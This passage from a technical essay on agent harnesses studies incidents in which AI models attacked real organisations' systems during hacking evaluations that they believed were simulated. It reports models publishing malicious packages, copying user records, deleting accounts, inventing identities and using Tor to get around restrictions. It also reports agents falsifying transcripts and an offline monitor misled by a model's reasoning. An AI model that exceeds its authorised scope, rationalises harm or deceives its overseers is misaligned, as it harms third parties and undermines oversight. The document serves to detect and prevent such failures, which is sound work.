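Better information can raise *q*. When Mei and colleagues gave language models relevant tutorials for the software they were using, the share of plans that matched the documented procedure rose from 50–65% to 85–95%. Similarly, the shopping agent could read the shop's cancellation policy before predicting the fee.

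Checking results against predictions limits the harm a wrong prediction can do, though it doesn't make the predictions more accurate. If an agent carries out its ten-step plan without looking at the results, then in the 40% of cases where a prediction is wrong, it will take an average of about five more steps after the first error, all based on a false picture of the world. If the harness compares the results after every step and catches the error, the agent takes none of these steps. When checks are slow or cost money, the harness can check only before actions that the agent can't undo.

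## What agents do when they believe a real system is simulated

An agent can keep its predictions separate from its observations and still be wrong about whether the system it is observing is real. In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that Anthropic had told them were simulated. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July and a fourth in September, after searching old transcripts.

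All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test a model's hacking ability by having it break into a computer set up for the exercise and find a secret, called the flag. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. None of the prompts said which machines Claude was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

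The table summarises what happened, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | What it did | How it described its target | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It ran out of tokens |
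| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, copied user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
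| Internal research model | Broke into a company's system while looking for a target that had shut down | Simulated, until near the end | It recognised a real company |

None of these four incidents was an execution leak, because the models meant to take the actions they took. Mythos 5 and the research model made mode errors. Opus 4.7 correctly believed that its target was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. The early Opus 4.6 also never called its surroundings simulated. Knowing what was real would therefore not have prevented all four incidents.

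### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the open network. On this account, the models' belief that the systems were simulated was false but arguably reasonable, because the prompt had ruled out internet access, designers of such exercises often add realistic details, and the task was to attack something. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend).

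The evidence for this came mostly from the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was in fact correct.

By September, Anthropic had run experiments on the transcripts and concluded that the models themselves had two faults. One, which it called biased reasoning, was a tendency to interpret evidence selectively to justify what the model was doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said its earlier claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied on what Claude said it believed.

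Most of the experiments were replays, in which the researchers cut off a saved transcript at a chosen point, sometimes edited it, and let the model continue. For longer replays, another Claude model invented the tools' replies. A replay can show whether changing one piece of evidence changes the next action. But the transcript still contains everything the model did before the cut, including any harm, so the model may behave differently than it would from a fresh start. The researchers also used language models to classify most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

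### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address whether it was real in 27%.

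The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5. The researchers asked the fresh copies the question directly, while the original model had to raise it without being asked. The copies also hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave the original model a good reason to doubt that anything was real.

How long that reason should have lasted is partly a matter of arithmetic. Each new piece of evidence should multiply the odds that the network is real by a factor *L*, which is how many times likelier that evidence is on a real network than on a simulated one:

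new odds = old odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ.

Suppose the prompt convinces an agent that the odds of a real network are only 1 to 1,000, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. Seven independent pieces are then enough to make a real network more likely than a simulated one, since 3⁷ is 2,187. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The evidence wasn't really independent, because the single assumption that someone had built a convincing copy of the internet would explain hundreds of realistic replies. But Mythos 5 never tested that assumption systematically. It also tried to obtain money and a phone number, which an exercise probably wouldn't require.

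The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure was around 15% about 180 actions later and close to zero by the time the model published the package. The evidence hadn't weakened, so Anthropic thinks the model's own earlier reasoning and actions had biased it.

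Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read (27% of the time, compared with 13% when asked normally). When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2% at most.

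Even 1% may be too high a chance to ignore. Let *p* be the chance that the target is real, *B* the benefit of completing the exercise if it is simulated, and *H* the harm if it isn't. Going ahead is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which means

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose attacking a real company would do 1,000 times as much harm as completing the exercise would do good. The agent should then stop unless the chance that the company is real is below about 0.1%. An agent can therefore be fairly sure that it is in a simulation and still be reckless to continue.

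### Evidence that changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did

The researchers edited the tool outputs just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, to see whether better evidence would have stopped it. When they added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate information, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at the real package index "or a very complete simulation" and would proceed either way.

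An unambiguous statement worked better. When the researchers added a line to a tool's output saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, though, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

They also tried reminding the model to deal only with the machines, services and accounts named in its task. How well the reminder worked depended on how recently the model had read it.

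| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped at once |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity outweigh the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model transcripts. Repeating the reminder before every action would probably help, but Mythos 5 still continued in one in ten replays even when the reminder came last in its context, so the harness would still need a gate.

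### The research model that stopped

When its target disappeared, the internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet.

Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation: a few replies came back implausibly fast, and a well-known public storage site was missing. But the model seems to have weighed the evidence unevenly. It described 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy, shown the same observations one at a time, described 66% of them that way. When the researchers replayed this stretch of reasoning, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. Unlike Mythos 5, it at least partly admitted its bias every time they asked.

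Much later, the model noticed the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and ended the attack. In July, Anthropic had counted this in the model's favour and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But the decision seems to have been lucky. When researchers replayed the run from the turn where the model had originally stopped, letting it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

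| Change made before the replay | Replays in which the research model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details edited to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the target is real | 100% |

In the last three rows, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reasoning and let it continue. The results suggest that the model would leave a real company alone once it accepted that the company was real. But evidence rarely convinced it of this, even when the evidence included the company's name.

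A low chance of stopping at any one moment could still add up. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If the same mistaken belief drives every decision, the model might never stop.

### Permission to give up, and permission to attack

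The research model attacked outsiders only after its task had become impossible. In another set of replays, the researchers told it that it could end the task with a command if the environment had failed, and that it wouldn't lose anything. When the replays started at the point where it discovered that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. Offering a way out seems to work much better before the model has started looking for another route.

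The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to abort. A fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's machine. Anthropic hasn't studied this transcript as closely as the others, but it is less worried about this incident, partly because the model tried to abort.

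Opus 4.7 needed a different correction, because its mistake was usually about permission. When asked, it identified its target as a real company 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also claimed to be authorised to access the system. Its usual explanation was that the organisers must have arranged this with the company, since the exercise network could reach the system. After the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the model still interacted with the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the system. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

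When the researchers followed up by asking Opus 4.7 who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no such permission. In replays without these questions, it raised the issue of permission only 1.5% of the time. A harness could ask an agent these questions before any action against a new system, but checking the system against a list of permitted ones would be safer.

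### What the models' internal activity suggests

If Mythos 5 privately recognised that the internet was real, it was misrepresenting its beliefs as well as reasoning badly. The researchers looked for signs of this with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in a paragraph of ordinary language. In 234 actions, the model had explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description included a sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained none.

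Another tool measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. When Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool detected activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps", which the model hadn't written, at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in similar passages.

These results are weak because the tool that writes descriptions can produce false ones, and its output can be read in more than one way. In 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the tool repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic treats the internal evidence as inconclusive by itself and found no evidence in the reasoning that Mythos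 5 knew it was being misleading.

The case for biased reasoning doesn't depend on whether the model's belief is sincere. A model could sincerely hold a badly supported belief, as the patient CW did when he thought he was only imagining his hand movements.

### Checks from outside Anthropic

Anthropic ran nearly all of these experiments on its own models. In September it announced an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR would have access to further transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

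METR had not published the investigation by mid-November 2026. Two other METR publications on Anthropic are easy to confuse with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

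The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently studied the same behaviour after a separate incident in its own testing of Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often claimed that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

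Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in Claude and other companies' models, though Mythos 5 showed the problem most strongly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model carried out attacks outside its task more often than two of its predecessors. Everything in that test was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

### Newer models

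Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to test later models. In one, the model could find the flag only by going outside the limits of the exercise. In another, the model had an ordinary coding task that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. A third set of scenarios measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

| Result | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
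|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a severely harmful action in the simulated exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Average biased-reasoning score | about 4 | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

The newer models also did better in most replays of the original incidents. The exception was the point at which the research model had begun to engage neighbouring systems, where Opus 5 almost never held back.

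Anthropic is cautious about these numbers. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their environment was simulated. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. It also wrote the messages presented as coming from people, which may have revealed the simulation. Nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use would face an impossible task with unclear limits.

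Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm. The second change is more encouraging than the totals because it would still protect people if the models mistook a real system for a simulated one.

Anthropic trains its models on many tasks that use mock websites or applications, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated. The rate fell during training, so the tasks don't seem to have consistently rewarded this behavior, and Anthropic found no single cause for it.

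Anthropic did identify one decision as a mistake: its choice of which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version partly on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released the other because employees found it more usable and the two had scored similarly on its alignment tests. In a later experiment, researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model's biased-reasoning score averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

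AISI and Anthropic don't fully agree on whether the newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise that they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### What a test can show if the model recognises it

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave little warning about Mythos 5, whose behaviour in them appeared roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. But in the simulated exercise built after the incidents, Opus 4.8 did something severely harmful in 39% of runs, less than half the rate for Mythos 5. None of the earlier tests included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

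More tests of this kind may not be enough if models can recognise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that this earlier model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The paper argues that developers and regulators should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

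For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports a different measure, the share of test transcripts in which the model's internal activity connected an awareness of being tested to something it chose to do. That share was 43%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. A model might be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks nothing is at stake. The incidents are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

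Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tests that none of the models could reliably distinguish from real use. This makes good behaviour in a test more informative. But if realistic surroundings often turn out to be simulated, realism stops being good evidence that a system is real, and a model that relies on it will make more mode errors.

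Researchers also disagree about how to count bad behaviour when a model correctly says it is in a simulation. Anthropic considers it less concerning if something in the simulation revealed that it was one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a fault even then. Their position seems safer, given how readily Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was simulated.

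### How much should depend on the agent's judgement

AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic agrees that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further, describing the incidents as one problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four failures by models. The experiments support putting containment first, since a safeguard is of limited use if a few turns of activity can cancel it.

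But containment doesn't explain why models behaved so differently when they had the same opportunity. It is also less complete outside a test, because a shopping agent has to reach the shop to do its job, while a hacking exercise can run without the internet. Anthropic argues that Claude should behave well when other protections fail, and AISI adds that this matters more as models work on long tasks without supervision. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, says it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

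An agent that plans can't follow that advice inside its own rollouts, but it can follow it for any call the harness sends to the shop, even if the shop looks like a test copy. It shouldn't try to work out from clocks and certificates whether the shop is live.

The harness was also wrong in all four incidents, so someone should test the connection before each run instead of trusting a line in the prompt. The agent also needs a way to report that its surroundings don't match its instructions, and a stop command that works on the first try.

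## Detecting leaks and estimating how often they occur

An agent may not notice its own execution leaks, so someone outside the agent has to look for them. A designer can match every real effect with a decision to act, plant marked accounts in the simulations, watch the network traffic that leaves the planner, and try to cause leaks on purpose. The deliberate tests should run before release and after every change to the model or harness, and the other checks should keep running while customers use the agent.

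### Match real effects with decisions to act

The harness should record simulated calls in one place and commits in another. For the kettle order, a commit record would hold the order number, the £5 fee the customer accepted and the time of the "go ahead". A separate program lists what has actually changed, using sources the agent can't edit, such as the shop's order history, the bank statement and the mail server's log. It then looks for a commit record that accounts for each change.

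The agent's own transcript can't be used as the list of real effects. When Redwood Research examined transcripts from an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them.

| Commit record | Real effect | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The simulation had no outside effect |
| No | Yes | An execution leak, unless someone else made the change |
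| Yes | Yes | An intended action, though the customer may not have approved it |
| Yes | No | The action failed or never reached the shop, and the agent may have reported it as done |

To rule out changes made by someone else, the agent needs its own account or key at the shop. Otherwise a customer who cancels an order on the website will look like a leak.

The harness has to write the commit record when the customer approves the plan, before any call goes out. If the function that sends calls to the shop also wrote the commit records, every leak would have a record that seemed to authorise it. The program that checks for leaks also has to compare times. If a simulated cancellation leaked at 10:02 and the customer said "go ahead" at 10:05, a program that compared only order numbers would find one cancellation and one commit, and miss the leak.

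This matching finds only actions that the agent never decided to take. When GPT-5.4 mini treated a question about cancelling as an order to cancel, it did decide to act, so a harness might well have recorded a commit. Finding such cases requires comparing the commits with what customers wrote.

### Plant accounts that appear only in simulations

A designer can detect leaks by giving every simulated customer an email address on a domain that the designer owns and uses for nothing else. No real message should go there, so any message that arrives reveals a leak. If each run uses a different address, the message also shows which run leaked. Phone numbers, delivery addresses and web links can work the same way.

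If the team in Pan's story had planted one of its own email addresses among the made-up customers, it would have received one of the real emails instead of learning of the problem from a former customer.

Marked accounts can also expose delayed leaks. If the agent saves a simulated order for a made-up customer in its memory and carries it out a week later, the confirmation still goes to the planted address.

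Checks that look for a marker miss any leak that doesn't carry it. For example, when the agent simulates cancelling the customer's own order, the call contains a real order number instead of a marker. A designer could also have the agent simulate cancelling a made-up order, but if that call leaked, the shop would probably reject the unknown number and record the attempt only in its error log. It would be better for the shop to create a few genuine test orders and raise an alarm whenever anyone tried to change one.

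The marked details also need to look ordinary. An agent that sees an obviously fake address may conclude that everything around it is fake, and may then behave differently than it does for customers.

### Watch what leaves the planner

A planner running in its own process should contact only the model's server, the world model and the go-between program that fetches prices. An attempt to reach anything else should trigger an alarm, even if the connection fails.

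AISI discovered the incident in its tests of Mythos 5 and other models on the morning of 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

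AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, across seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it invented identities to persuade a project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

These actions weren't execution leaks, because the agents meant to send what they sent. The agents didn't escape from a sandbox either, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. It is unclear whether the actions were mode errors, because AISI calls its evidence about what the agents believed mixed and says it can't be certain when they understood that they were acting on the real world. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had allowed open internet access, but he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that access and with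 the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off.

The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Because AISI allowed internet access, most connections looked normal, and the alert came only because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. An agent that used ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside each test's scope.

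This kind of monitoring is harder with a shopping agent, because a leaked cancellation goes to the same web address as a legitimate price check, and encryption hides the difference from anyone watching the network. The go-between therefore has to log the kind of request as well as its destination.

A designer also can't count on the people affected to report a leak. When Anthropic first disclosed its hacking incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed anything.

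### Try to cause a leak

Tests should recreate the conditions in which earlier faults appeared. They can run against a copy of the shop filled with marked accounts, so that a leak does no harm. Everything between the model and the shop should still match the version customers will use.

| Test | Fault it might expose |
|---|---|
| Ask what cancelling would cost, naming the order earlier in the conversation | The model takes a question as an order |
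| Approve one plan while other simulations are still running | Simulations share one mode setting |
| Pause, resume and condense a planning session | The harness loses the mode or an instruction |
| Have the planner hand work to a subagent | The subagent starts without the restrictions |
| Run the same requests with streaming on and off | The parser treats calls inside the reasoning differently |
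| End a session after planning and return to it later | The agent carries out a stored plan that nobody approved |

Some tests should be impossible to complete within the rules. For example, the shop might reveal its cancellation fee only after a customer cancels. A good agent would say that it can't find out the fee, while a reckless one might cancel the order to learn it. In other tests, a task that is impossible by accident can confuse the results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for ways around its limits.

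Anthropic also recommends having the model test its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, and the test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

The designer should count the calls that the gate blocks as well as those that get through. Blocked calls can give early warning, much as muscle recordings in RBD can show that the block on movement is failing before the sleeper acts out a dream. If the gate stops 40 simulated cancellations in a day, no order has changed, but the planner is sending calls it should not send.

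The detectors need testing too. A tester should send an unapproved cancellation of a marked order past the gate and check that the matching program raises an alarm. Without this test, a lack of alarms could mean either that the agent has no leaks or that the detector is broken. Another test should confirm that a real cancellation still goes through when the customer approves it.

### What a test with no leaks can establish

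In August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A result like this is more reassuring if there were many chances for something to go wrong.

If each simulated call has a probability *p* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that reasonably fits a result of zero is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

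(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the leak rate because, if the true rate were higher, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no leaks. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

A designer therefore needs about 300,000 simulated calls without a leak to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. In the 600-call kitchen task, the rate had to be no more than about 1 in 60,000 to keep the chance of any leak below 1%, and establishing that would take 180,000 calls without a leak. A thousand such calls would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 333, and at that rate most runs of the kitchen task would have a leak.

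Finding one leak raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the designer then fixes the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier calls were made by the old system.

Two adjustments raise the bound. First, calls that couldn't change anything provide little evidence about the risk of a wrong cancellation. If a tenth of the 300,000 calls could change something, the bound for those calls is 1 in 10,000. Second, detectors miss some leaks. If they catch a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so a detector that catches half the leaks doubles the bound. The deliberate leaks sent past the gate give an estimate of *d*.

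### Why 600 calls may count as one

The 3/*n* rule assumes that calls leak independently, but calls in the same run share a model, a prompt, a mode setting and a history. Anthropic had the same problem when it questioned Mythos 5 about its actions. It noted that repeated samples at the same action were so strongly correlated that more of them would hardly improve precision.

Suppose the 300,000 calls come from 500 kitchen tasks of 600 calls each, and the only possible fault is a misspelt mode setting that leaks every call in a task. The fault then had only 500 chances to appear, so the upper bound is 3/500, or about 1 task in 167. This is 600 times higher than the figure of 1 in 100,000.

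Most faults probably lie somewhere between these extremes. A rule of thumb from survey sampling gives the equivalent number of independent calls:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of calls per run and *ρ* is the correlation between two calls in the same run. Even with *ρ* at only 0.01, the 300,000 calls are worth about 43,000, and the bound rises to about 1 in 14,000. Shorter, more varied runs would give a better bound for the same number of calls.

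The AISI incident illustrates the difficulty. The 19 actions amount to about 16 per 100 runs, but only 8% of runs contained any. According to AISI, the actions formed a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

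The average also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Even if those 44 runs were independent, the true rate for these five models together could be as high as about 7% by the 3/*n* rule.

Real use will also include requests that no test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to estimate the risk from them. Each request has its own probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, and the method measures how quickly this probability rises among the riskiest requests in a test. From 1,000 requests, for example, it compares the top 1% with the top 0.1% and uses the increase to predict the probability for the top 0.001%, or one request in 100,000.

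As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest 1% of questions about cancelling each leak at least once in 100,000 tries, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 10,000. If the probability keeps rising tenfold each time the share of questions shrinks tenfold, the riskiest 0.001% will leak about once in 100 tries. These forecasts can depend heavily on which requests the test included. They also don't account for faults unrelated to the request, such as a bad update to the parser.

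### Searching old transcripts

A company that hasn't been recording real effects can still search its old transcripts for leaks. The results depend heavily on which transcripts it includes, as Anthropic's two searches show.

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the second day of the review, it had found three incidents across six runs. But the review left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026.

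Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed each of these in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

These numbers don't provide a reliable rate. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 24,000, while seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is thousands of times lower because the larger collection included huge numbers of transcripts in which a similar incident was much less likely or even impossible, not because the models had become that much safer. For an execution leak, the useful denominator is the number of simulated calls that could have had a real effect if the gate had failed.

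A two-stage search also misses any incident that the first stage discards. If the first stage keeps 95% of the incidents and the second detects 90% of those, the search finds about 86%. Searching for web addresses suits hacking incidents, but it would miss a leak like the one in Pan's story, which only a record of real effects would reveal.

"Nothing else as severe" also does not rule out smaller problems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of milder misbehaviour, including a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effect. The company has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

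Reviewing only a sample of runs takes less work but is likely to miss rare events. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. If a company reviews 5% of its runs and only one run contains a leak, the company has a 5% chance of finding that leak.

### Monitors that read actions and monitors that read reasoning

A monitor automatically checks an agent's activity, either before each action runs or afterwards. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of three of its incidents to see which would have caught the incidents.

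| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers, shown only the actions | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Claude Code's action classifier | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor that reads the reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |
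| The same offline monitor without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | No figure | Would probably have missed it |

The offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, failed on Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's repeated claim that the internet was simulated. When researchers stripped the transcripts to the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, leaving out the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 times as many actions.

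But removing the reasoning isn't always better. In the research model's transcript, the harm wasn't obvious from the actions alone, and the monitor detected it only because the model eventually wrote about it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating any alarm from either run, would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

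A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning would be especially weak against execution leaks. A planning agent is supposed to write that a cancellation is only simulated, and it is usually right. When the call leaks, the agent mistakenly writes the same thing. The monitor should therefore get each call's destination from the harness and raise an alarm if a call described as simulated is going to the real shop.

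Claude Code's action classifier did badly on the research model, probably because the attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow. The classifier also lets the agent try again after it blocks an action. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried slight variations of the blocked action, while Opus 4.7 usually gave up the attack. The hacking classifiers are stricter, since one flagged turn can end the session, but they would not flag a cancelled kettle order.

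After the incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, though it was designed with those incidents in mind. Anthropic uses a modified version during training so that models don't learn to evade the monitor.

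Action classifiers can catch many more dangerous commands than people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Their rejection rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

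The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command. They reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Asking the customer to approve the whole kettle plan may therefore be a better safeguard than asking about each call.

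Anthropic reports that in another test, the classifier missed 7% of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had devised to defeat it. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in ordinary use. The figure is even less informative about execution leaks, which may involve ordinary commands.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose 10 of a million simulated calls leak, and the monitor catches 89% of leaks but flags 1% of harmless calls. It will catch about nine leaks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,100 will be real. Matching real effects with commit records should produce far fewer false alarms, because it checks whether anyone decided to take the action instead of judging whether the action looks suspicious.

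### What internal probes might add

A probe is a simple program that reads a model's internal activity for signs of a particular idea or intention. To detect leaks, a probe could check whether the model is treating a call as simulated or real. If the probe indicated "simulated" but the call was about to be sent to the shop, the harness could hold the call.

A planning agent would supply plenty of training data, because the harness already tracks which calls are simulated and which the customer has approved. A designer could use this data to find a direction in the model's activity that separates the two kinds of call, as Kunz and colleagues did for attempted and inner speech. Nobody seems to have tried this for execution leaks.

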